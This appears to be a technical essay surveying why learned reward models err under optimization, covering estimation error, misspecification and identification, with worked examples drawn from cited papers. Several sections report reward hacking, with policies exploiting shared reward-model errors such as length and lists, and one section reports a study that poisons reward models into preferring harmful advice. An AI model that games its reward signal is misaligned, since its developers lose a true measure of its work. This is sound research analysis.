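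Where there are no data, the protection comes entirely from the assumptions. Weights of length at most B change the reward along z by at most B·‖z‖, a limit that follows from the bound B without any labels. If the true weights are longer than B, the pessimistic value may not be low enough. The protection also depends heavily on realizability, which rules out any reward that is not linear in the features. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, their error bound gains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

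In an example from Liu and colleagues, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The annotator preferred a to b in the dataset's only comparison, and c was never compared. DPO can fit this label perfectly by never giving b, however the policy divides its probability between a and c. One such policy gives c half the time, up from 10% under the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards imitating the preferred response, the policy always gives a.

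The added term solves the problem without providing any information about c. If the true reward of c were 2 instead of 0, the dataset could be the same, and the method would still always produce response a. More comparisons of a with b would not change this, but sampling new pairs from the reference policy would, because it produces c 10% of the time.

### Competing with the best covered policy

Defenders of the theory can reply that it guarantees a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover well, not accuracy on unfamiliar responses. Jiang and Xie explain the idea with a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. The pessimistic learner computes an interval for each option's average reward and picks the option whose interval has the highest lower end.

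Suppose the best option is worth 1, but its interval runs from −2 to 4 because the data hardly include it. Another option is worth 0.8, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.85. If the intervals are valid, a learner that picks the option with the highest lower end gets at least 0.75. It therefore loses at most 0.25, even with so little data on the best option. The same reasoning applies to Zhu and colleagues' bound, because the bound still holds if any other policy replaces π*.

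This is a good answer to the objection that the theory ignores missing data, but it changes what the theory explains. A pessimistic policy can do well even if the reward model is badly wrong about responses the policy never gives, so the success of pessimism does not show that the reward model's error was estimation error.

The guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds. POWER, Rashidinejad and Tian's pessimistic method, finds the best policy in their Type I example once N is large enough, but loses more than 0.2 in their Type II example. The reference policy often gives the good response there, but the data barely cover it, so competing with the best covered policy leaves the developers with a worse policy than the one they started with. Rashidinejad and Tian address this by weakening the labels of rarely compared pairs during training, which keeps the policy's preferences about those pairs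 close to their initial values.

When a policy's coverage coefficient is infinite, the bound on regret relative to that policy is infinite too. In Zhu and colleagues' version, a positive λ keeps the coefficient finite, but the coefficient grows like √n and cancels the decline in f, so the bound levels off at a constant multiple of B. Guarantees relative to covered policies still hold, but a method that relies on all-policy coverage loses its whole guarantee if one policy is uncovered.

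Some infinite coefficients are harmless. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies, so the coefficient of the first response is infinite, yet comparing the two responses is enough to choose between them. Subtracting the second response's features from both lowers the coefficient to at most 1 without changing which policy is best.

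Jiang and Xie note that a feature-based coefficient can be finite even when the probability ratio is infinite. If annotators saw only responses with flattery of 0 or 1, a linear reward model could still learn to score a flattery of 4 correctly by extrapolating linearly. If the true penalty for flattery rose faster than linearly, the model would be wrong at 4, and more comparisons at 0 and 1 would not correct it.

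Other papers rule out infinite coefficients by assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and Liu and colleagues consider only policies whose responses the reference policy could also give. Language models often satisfy these assumptions because they give every possible next token a probability above zero. Under either assumption, the coefficient is finite, and every extrapolation error in a realizable model counts as estimation error.

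However, the coefficient can be extremely large. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 10%, the whole response has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a policy that always produces that response has a coefficient of 10¹⁰⁰. The reward model's error on that response may be estimation error by definition, but annotators could not make enough comparisons from this source to be likely to include it. If developers sample with a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens, as many do, the response's probability can be exactly zero, in which case the definition no longer applies.

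## The case for misspecification: the error remains with unlimited data

If a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the developers' usual source still gave wrong scores to the responses an optimized policy produces, the cause would have to be the set-up rather than estimation error. The fault could lie in, for example, the class of functions, the formula that links rewards to labels, or the labels themselves.

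Statisticians have a precise version of this argument for covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi state it for regression in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2024), building on Shimodaira (2000). If the model class contains the true function, that function fits both distributions best, so unlimited training data lead to the right answer on both. Otherwise, the best fits to the two distributions may differ, and unlimited training data lead only to the best fit to the training distribution. The argument assumes that every input that can occur in use also had some probability of occurring in training.

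### Loose uses of the word

Some papers on reward models use "misspecification" for any gap between the learned reward and the true one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write that the learned reward is always somewhat misspecified "due to insufficient data, human biases, and other factors". But insufficient data causes estimation error, which misspecification is supposed to exclude.

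Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also introduces reward misspecification by noting that developers estimate the reward from finite preference data. The paper then models the learned reward as

learned reward = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α measures how well the reward model is aligned. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimized policy shifts further towards responses that score well on this mixture, including those with high s and low q.

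This formula fits several causes. In the flattery example, s could be flattery. The reward model might favour flattery because six of ten labels happened to favour it, because no compared pair differed in how flattering the responses were, or because annotators enjoy it. More data from the same source would correct only the first error. So when a paper attributes overoptimization to a "misspecified" reward, more data might still help.

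### How a small misspecification grows

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that even a slightly misspecified model class can produce large errors on unfamiliar inputs. The paper studies regression with numerical labels instead of comparisons, so its results apply to reward models by analogy. In this analogy, the input x is a prompt and response, and the label y is a noisy rating.

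Training and test inputs come from different distributions, but the average label for each input, f*(x), is the same in both. The learner has no information about the test distribution. The only restriction is that no input is more than C∞ times as likely in testing as in training. For instance, best-of-100 selection from the reference policy satisfies this with C∞ = 100.

The model class F contains finitely many functions. None has to equal f*, but at least one, written f̄, must be within ε∞ of f* at every input. This is a strong condition, because f̄ must be nearly right on the test inputs too. Training picks the function with the lowest mean squared error on n examples, a method known as least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's mean squared error on the test distribution is at most a constant times

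C∞·ε∞² + C∞·log(|F|/δ)/n

where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

The second term is estimation error. A large C∞ makes it bigger, but it still disappears as n grows. The first term does not depend on n. On the training distribution, f̄ has a mean squared error of at most ε∞², and the least-squares solution with unlimited data does at least as well. Its test error is at most C∞ times its training error, because no input is more than C∞ times as likely in testing as in training. Amortila and colleagues call this effect misspecification amplification.

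They also construct a case in which the error really becomes this large. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every label is a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1, so f* is 1/2 everywhere. Test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/C∞. The class contains only two functions:

- f̄ equals 1/2 + ε∞ everywhere.
- f_bad equals 1/2 outside the test region and 1/2 + ζ inside it, where ζ is slightly less than √C∞·ε∞.

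On the training distribution, f_bad has a mean squared error of ζ²/C∞, just below ε∞². With unlimited data, least squares therefore chooses f_bad. On the test distribution, its mean squared error is ζ², which is almost C∞·ε∞².

Take ε∞ = 0.05 and C∞ = 100, so that ζ can be anything below 0.5. The table uses ζ = 0.49.

| | f̄ | f_bad |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the 99% of training inputs outside the test region | 0.05 | 0 |
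| Error on the 1% inside it | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Mean squared error in training | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Mean squared error in testing | 0.0025 | 0.24 |

As ζ approaches 0.5, the test error of f_bad approaches 0.25, a hundred times that of f̄.

More data from the same source makes least squares more likely to pick the wrong function. The average training losses of the two functions differ by only 0.0001, so with 10,000 examples least squares picks f_bad only about 56% of the time. With a million examples it does so about 92% of the time, and with ten million almost always.

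To developers, this would look like a pure failure of extrapolation. The chosen function is exactly right on 99% of the training distribution and goes wrong only on a kind of input that was rare in training. With enough held-out data from the same source, it would score better than f̄. Unlimited data from that source would not help, but a slightly larger share of data from the test region would. If that region made up 1.05% of the training distribution instead of 1%, f̄ would have the lower training error, and least squares would choose it. Yet the cause is a misspecification of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because if the class also contained f*, least squares would find it with enough data.

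Nobody knows how often this amplification happens in real reward models, and Amortila and colleagues leave the question to future work. The construction lets training choose between only two functions, whereas a neural network can represent a vast number.

### Disagreement-based regression

Since f̄ is already in the class, a better rule for choosing between functions could avoid amplification without new data or a richer class. Least squares preferred f_bad because its small advantage on most inputs outweighed a large error on a few. Amortila and colleagues' method, disagreement-based regression, ignores small advantages by comparing two functions only where their predictions differ by at least a threshold η. It chooses the f that minimizes

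max over g in F of (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)·[(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

where W(x) is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ η and 0 otherwise. The maximum measures how badly f loses to its strongest rival on the inputs where the two disagree.

In the example, η is 3ε∞, or 0.15. The two functions differ by more than η only inside the test region, where the gap is 0.44 compared with 0.05 outside, so the method counts only the inputs inside. On those inputs, f_bad has a mean squared error of 0.24 and f̄ has 0.0025, so the method chooses f̄. With 10,000 examples, about 100 fall in the test region, enough to make the choice of f̄ almost certain.

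In general, with high probability, the method's test error is at most

17ε∞² + a constant × C∞·log(|F|/δ)/n

The part that remains with unlimited data no longer includes C∞. Most of the factor of 17 comes from inputs where the chosen function is within 4ε∞ of the truth, since its squared error there can reach 16ε∞². In the example, the guarantee is 0.0425, which is much worse than f̄ achieves but far below 0.25.

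Other standard methods fail on the same example or need more information. The star algorithm can blend functions from the class. In the limiting case ζ = 0.5, it averages f̄ and f_bad equally and has a test error of 0.076. Choosing the function with the smallest maximum error can fail because a single noisy label can determine the choice. Shimodaira's remedy, importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by how much more likely the input is in testing than in training. It would choose f̄, but only if the learner knew the test distribution or could estimate it.

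Disagreement-based regression has demanding requirements. Its guarantee assumes a finite function class, bounded labels and predictions, a finite C∞, and a function in the class that is nearly right everywhere. The threshold must be at least 3ε∞, although a variant can set it from the data. The method also appears computationally intractable, because the on–off filter makes the objective very hard to minimize. Amortila and colleagues leave infinite classes and other loss functions to future work, and a neural reward model trained on comparisons would need both.

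The method cannot make up for missing data either. If the test region had probability zero in training, the two functions would never differ by more than 0.05 on a training example, so the method would have no basis for choosing between them. Weaker forms of coverage may not be enough. Amortila and colleagues point out that earlier lower bounds in reinforcement learning make amplification unavoidable when the data cover a policy only in a feature-based sense, such as the one Zhu and colleagues' coefficient measures.

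Least squares can end up with a large error that disagreement-based regression avoids, even when both use the same misspecified class and the same unlimited data. The class alone therefore does not explain the error, which also depends on the choice of loss and the distribution of the training data.

### A different limit for each comparison distribution

Reward models learn from comparisons, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they converge to. Let p*(y₁, y₂) be the true probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. With unlimited data, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimizing

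average over compared pairs of KL(p*(y₁, y₂) ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where KL measures how far the model's predicted preference is from the true one, and the average is over the comparison distribution. Training therefore finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it.

If some reward function in the class reproduces every preference, it makes every term zero, and the weights do not matter as long as they are positive. If none does, improving the fit on one pair may worsen it on another, and the weights determine the compromise. A misspecified reward model therefore has a different limit for each comparison distribution. For example, the model without a flattery term learned a different weight on correctness for each mix of pairs.

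*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how much the weights can matter. DPO's implicit reward depends on the policy's parameters, so a restricted policy class also restricts the rewards it can express. In the example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has one adjustable parameter and can express only rewards of the form (a, −a, 0). The table shows the fit for different mixes of comparisons, with unlimited, correctly generated labels.

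| Comparisons | Reward of y₁ | Reward of y₂ | Reward of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only y₁ with y₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 90% y₁ with y₃, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the best response has the lowest learned reward. If the other two pairs are equally common, y₁ has a higher learned reward than y₂ once comparisons of y₁ with y₃ exceed about 65% of the total. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and the KL penalty has strength 1, DPO lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.87 in the last row. The reference policy gives every response often and annotators compare every pair, so poor coverage does not explain the drop.

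Pukdee and colleagues tested their account by training small neural networks on two kinds of synthetic preferences. The first kind followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The second was altered so that no Bradley–Terry reward could reproduce it, but it had the same best-fitting reward as the first. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached that best fit in both cases. The average error in predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry data and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered data, while the gap between the two stayed between 3.1 and 4.3 points. More data reduced the estimation error in both cases but could not remove the error due to misspecification.

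Disagreement among annotators can cause the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers two equally common types of annotator, each following the Bradley–Terry formula with its own rewards.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

No single Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the combined preferences. If y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses and y₁ and y₂ are equally common, DPO ranks y₂ above y₁, in line with the average rewards, but if y₃ makes up 4%, DPO reverses that ranking. Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with infinite data and complete coverage, and that similar conclusions hold for RLHF with a separate reward model.

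They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They calculated how the four answers would rank, using rewards estimated for each political group. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed which answer ranked first.

A larger reward model would not help in this example. The average reward may well be in the model class, but it cannot be inferred from anonymous labels, because they do not show how strongly each type of annotator feels. The error is closer to a misspecified objective than to a misspecified model class.

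### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues ask how much damage optimizing an imperfect reward can do. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, so extreme values are relatively common. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

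If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy reaches any desired average learned reward while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as one likes. To construct such a policy, take all responses with a learned reward above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average learned reward, and when t is large it costs roughly

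KL ≈ (c/t)·log((c/t)/P(U > t))

Suppose c = 10. If P(U > t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the cost is 0.16 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If P(U > t) = e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the cost stays near 10 however large t is.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can gain almost no true reward, even though its learned reward can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They note that such policies exist but that training may not find them.

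Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. This extends Gao and colleagues' observation that independent, normally distributed noise does not make the gold reward fall.

It matters a great deal here whether the error is independent of the true reward. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then brings the average true reward back to zero, because the highest scores come almost entirely from responses with ordinary true reward and large errors.

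Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on a chatbot's responses. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average learned reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 units. Since overoptimization occurs anyway, they suspect that errors and true reward are dependent, perhaps because responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

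None of these theorems depends on where the error came from. A heavy-tailed error would have the same consequences whether it came from random variation in the labels, a missing feature or biased annotators. Although the paper's full title refers to "reward misspecification", its results are no more evidence for misspecification than for estimation error.

### Whether large reward models are misspecified at all

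The main objection to the misspecification view is that reward models, as large neural networks, may well be able to represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for DPO. A policy with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional family of rewards, and there are vastly more than d possible prompts and responses, so almost all conceivable reward functions lie outside the family. The same argument applies to a separate reward model. But the true reward may still be one the model can express, because it presumably depends on features such as correctness and tone, which a pretrained language model may already represent well.

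An error that remains with unlimited data does not prove misspecification. In the flattery example with s = 0, the error remained even though the model class contained the true reward. Kato and colleagues' version of the argument excludes this case by assuming that training covers every input the model will receive. Likewise, Pukdee and colleagues' theorem guarantees correct preferences only for pairs that annotators might compare.

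Defenders of the misspecification view can reply that the model must be able to represent the true reward and training must also select it. If the initial weights or the regularizer lead to the wrong function every time, it doesn't help developers that the class contains the right one. Amortila and colleagues' example is similar, since the class contained a nearly correct function but least squares did not select it.

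This reply is right about what matters in practice, but it stretches the meaning of "misspecification" and obscures the fact that the two errors need different remedies. Adding the true function to Amortila and colleagues' two-function class would remove the error without changing the data source. In the flattery example, a larger class would only add more functions that fit the comparisons equally well.

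## The case for a third category: the data do not determine the answer

In the worked example, when no compared pair differed in flattery, the reward model could not learn the right weight for flattery from any amount of data, even though the labels were correct and the model class contained the true reward. On a third view, this error needs its own category because the data do not determine that weight.

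Approximation error and estimation error are averages over the training distribution, so a reward model can have neither and still give any score to responses that annotators could never see.

### Identification and inference

Economists have called this an identification problem since the 1940s. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a researcher who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Questions the researcher still could not answer are problems of identification, while errors that come from having a finite sample are problems of statistical inference.

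Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, asks when a researcher can learn the average outcome at some input x₀. The input is "on the support" if there is a positive probability of observing inputs within any distance of x₀, however small. The researcher can then average the outcomes near x₀, using closer neighbours as the sample grows, and this average converges to the right answer under very weak assumptions. Off the support, where the researcher must extrapolate, no observation falls within some fixed distance of x₀. The true average there could be anything without changing the distribution of the data, so no sample can reveal it. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference outside the support.

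Even if we assume that the true function is continuous, we don't know how far from the data a prediction remains reliable. Extrapolation requires an assumption about the whole function, such as linearity, and that assumption may be false. Suppose again that annotators compare only responses with a flattery of 0 or 1, and that the reward for a flattery of v is b·v + c·v². Since v² = v at both values, the comparisons determine only the sum b + c, which is −1. At a flattery of 4, the reward is 4b + 16c, or −4 + 12c. A linear model (c = 0) gives −4 and a model with c = 0.5 gives +2, although both would perfectly fit an unlimited number of these comparisons.

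Reducing the risk of misspecification therefore makes identification harder. Restricting the class to linear functions lets the data determine the reward for responses unlike those in the data, but the true reward may not be linear. A wider class, such as large neural networks, is more likely to include the true reward, but the data no longer determine the reward for those responses.

Held-out data can show that a model fails on the support (the kinds of responses the data cover), but Manski calls failure off the support "inherently not detectable". Researchers can only judge which assumption is more plausible, or collect data where the rival models disagree. Manski (2026) adds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that more data cannot resolve an identification problem, though better data may ease it.

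Sometimes the data only narrow the answer to a range, which econometricians call partial identification. Manski illustrates this with missing survey answers, and the same arithmetic applies to reward models. Suppose 80% of an optimized policy's responses are of kinds that annotators compared, and annotators prefer these to the reference policy's responses 60% of the time. The other 20% are of a kind they never compared. The policy's overall win rate is at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% and at most 48% + 20% = 68%. This range includes 50%, and even unlimited data from the same source would not narrow it, so developers could not tell whether the policy had improved.

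### Which reward gaps the comparisons determine

Pukdee and colleagues give a formal version for reward models. They define the preference that a dataset contains for a pair of responses as

ω(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = P(x, y₁, y₂) / (P(x, y₁, y₂) + P(x, y₂, y₁))

where P(x, y₁, y₂) is the probability that a comparison has prompt x and that y₁ wins against y₂. If annotators never compare the pair, the formula is 0/0, so there is no preference for training to recover. That is why their guarantee for a correct model covers only "almost every" pair, leaving out any set with total probability zero under the comparison distribution. The definition of a correct model has the same gap, since it requires a match only on pairs that can occur.

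Preference data can determine the reward gap between two responses that annotators never compared directly. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. But if they compare A only with B, and C only with D, adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged. C can appear in thousands of comparisons with D while its reward relative to A remains undetermined.

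Many preference datasets contain only one pair for each prompt, so a reward model must generalize from other prompts to score any third response, even an ordinary one. The argument still applies only to responses unlike the preference data, because developers can check how the model scores ordinary responses with held-out comparisons from the same source.

### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers usually call a similar problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that could return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data but different behaviour elsewhere. If nothing in the procedure distinguishes between these models, the choice among them is arbitrary.

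They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the most accurate model on the training distribution is the wrong one. In one example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. An image classifier trained on the photographs relied on the ink, which improved its predictions in training but would be missing in normal use. Underspecification instead reflects "a lack of positivity, not a structural defect in the learning problem". In statistics, positivity means that every relevant case has some probability of appearing in the data.

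Training several models that differ only in something arbitrary, such as the random seed, could test this distinction. The models should all go wrong in the same way if the failure is structural, but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if the problem is underspecified.

This test cannot distinguish having no relevant data from having too little. D'Amour and colleagues require only that the models have similar accuracy, and in the worked example a few flattery pairs hardly affected accuracy. Their definition of underspecification therefore includes cases that more data from the same source would eventually resolve.

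### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues applied this test to reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a source text.

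The table gives results for Reddit summaries. The score gap is the difference between a reward model's average score for its own best-of-64 choices and the score that models from other pretraining seeds gave them.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same best-of-16 choice, same pretraining seed | Same best-of-16 choice, different pretraining seeds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% | 0.28 |
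| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% | 0.56 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.53 |

Chance agreement would be 6%, so the models had learned much in common. But models from different pretraining seeds chose different summaries more than half the time, and larger models agreed no more often than small ones. Results on the assistant task were similar: agreement across pretraining seeds was 41–44%, and the score gap was about 0.33 to 0.36 at every size.

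Equal accuracy does not show that the models agreed on familiar responses, because two models that are each right 69.3% of the time could disagree on as many as 61.4% of pairs. Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that unfamiliar responses caused the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues had the reward models rank a policy's summaries at intervals during the policy's training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

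Later work found similar variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and used them to score the responses in RewardBench. The variance between models averaged above 4, equivalent to a standard deviation of at least 2 points, and constant offsets did not explain it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point advantage raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 88%. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011 across five seeds, but the score on a part of the benchmark that tests subtle preferences varied by 0.072.

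### Errors that all the models shared

If different models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with groups of five reward models, using a larger T5 reward model to compare the resulting summaries with the starting policy's. With 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-64 selection, the summaries won 85.3% of comparisons when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% with five models from one pretraining seed, and 90.0% with five from different pretraining seeds.

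Averaging reward models did not prevent overoptimization. For the smallest models, weakening the KL penalty tenfold lowered the judge's score for the summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an average of five models pretrained with different seeds. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, detected more reward hacking.

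Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that every reward model in the group rewarded. Summaries roughly doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries with fewer numbers. On the assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.

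Missing data probably does not explain the lists. The reward models learned from about 22,000 comparisons, so 8% is about 1,800 preferred responses with lists, and about as many rejected ones had them. The models may instead have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, or annotators may have liked lists on certain prompts. Length is a better example of extrapolation. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy then produced summaries much longer than those the annotators had compared.

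The seed test, taken literally, would classify all these errors as structural, since every model made them. But models can also make the same error because they fill a gap in the data in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move to responses far from the data where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner".

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone. Each model's score is the true quality of the response plus that model's error. Adding any function h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error changes the shared error but leaves the scores, and therefore the disagreements between models, the same. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements of the responses in question.

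Shared errors also limit how much extra models can help. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. Their formula for the number of effective models is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors. A value of 1.5 implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The real correlation may be lower. Afrin and Shihab used another learned model as the measure of quality, and they show that noise in such a measure looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

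### What fills the gap

When the comparisons do not determine a response's score, the score depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others. For a reward model, this bias comes mainly from pretraining, architecture and the optimizer.

The evidence is strongest for pretraining. Besides the differences between seeds, Llama-based reward models differ from Gemma-based ones. Christian and colleagues tracked this gap over a training run on about 77,000 comparisons. It was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 language models, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" as the greatest thing ever. This difference generally grew with model size, so larger models may bring stronger biases to reward learning.

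The form of the reward also affects how well it generalizes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well than a separate reward model, especially under distribution shift.

When several functions fit the data equally well, the optimizer determines which one is learned. In the worked example, when right answers were always more flattering, gradient descent found the smallest weights that fit. Small weights are a reasonable notion of simplicity, but these gave flattery the wrong sign. Manski objects to similar reasoning in science, where researchers often use Occam's razor to choose among theories that fit the data. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

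### Whether extrapolation is random or systematic

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found a case where scores far from the data are highly systematic, although the differences between seeds might suggest that such scores are close to random. They took two strong public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of answers in one domain, either medical or financial advice. In every pair, they labelled the harmful answer as the better one. They then tested the models on 799 pairs written by a different language model, covering eight domains including careers, home repairs and computer security.

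Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. In pairs from the seven other domains, it preferred the harmful answer 86.0% of the time after training on medical advice and 97.3% after training on financial advice. After training on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one won, it preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of all test pairs.

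Nearly every preference flipped in the same direction, which random extrapolation would not produce. The models appear to have learned something like "harmful advice is better" instead of a rule about medicine or finance. The effect was weaker on less similar prompts. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two Llama-based models preferred the harmful answer only 16.9% and 36.9% of the time. The problem would have been hard to detect with a standard accuracy benchmark, because these two models' scores on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 and 79.0, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9.

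The same 1,000 pairs had different effects on other kinds of model. After DPO training on the medical pairs, the Llama language model favoured the harmful answer in 66.8% of test pairs, compared with 87.6% for the reward model. For Qwen, the figures were 30.0% and 91.5%. This fits the view that the form of the model helps determine how it extrapolates, although the language models started with different preferences and Puri and Prakash measured those preferences differently. DPO's weaker generalization was an advantage here because the labels were bad.

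The original reward models had learned from 26 million comparisons, which probably included similar advice, so this was not a test of responses with zero coverage. The new training overrode what the models had learned. None of the new pairs concerned home repairs or computer security, yet they changed the models' preferences in those domains. Systematic extrapolation can also help developers. If a reward model learns from ordinary comparisons that harmful advice is bad, it may extend that to topics no annotator covered.

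### A perfect reward signal

A thought experiment from alignment research separates extrapolation error from a wrong objective. Suppose developers have a perfect reward signal, but each use of it takes a lot of effort, such as careful human judgement. They therefore train a reward model on a limited number of these judgements and train an agent against it. The agent tries only to get a high score. It can plan, so it can find promising actions it has never tried.

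With 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, while developers might collect a few million comparisons. A function that fits the comparisons is likely to score some strange response above every good one, and an agent that searches well will find it. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's "dog" score, the result scores higher than any real photograph but does not look like a dog.

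In this story, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the objective is not misspecified, yet overoptimization can still occur.

Inductive bias is also the main reason to doubt the conclusion, because it makes training favor some of the functions that fit the data over others. If the reward model learned the right concepts in pretraining, its highest-scoring responses might be good, or at least good enough. The thought experiment shows that a perfect signal does not guarantee a good outcome, but it does not show how often the outcome would be bad. It also does not show that the error belongs in a third category, because the same problem would arise with a response that annotators might see once in a trillion comparisons.

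### Whether the probability is ever exactly zero

One could object that the third category is empty. Language models in principle give every string some probability, so every extrapolation error in a realizable reward model would be estimation error.

The formula for the optimized policy seems to strengthen this objection. It only reweights the reference policy's responses, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after optimization. If annotators compare unrestricted samples from the reference policy, and developers then optimize that same policy, the optimized policy can produce only responses that could have appeared in the comparisons.

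Eisenstein and colleagues note that annotated responses generally do not come from the policy that developers go on to optimize. In their own assistant task, the responses came from another company's larger model. Developers may also collect data with a sampling cut-off or a length limit and later train without it. Prompts can be new too, since comparisons collected last year could not include questions about this year's news. So exact zeros do occur, but only when the data collection does not match how developers use the reward model.

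At realistic sample sizes, a very small probability has much the same effect as zero. The table assumes one million comparisons (two million sampled responses). Its last column gives the score advantage at which a kind of response would make up half of the optimized policy's output, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Probability under the reference policy | Expected number in the data | Chance that the data contain none | Score advantage needed |
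|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 200 | practically 0 | 9.2τ |
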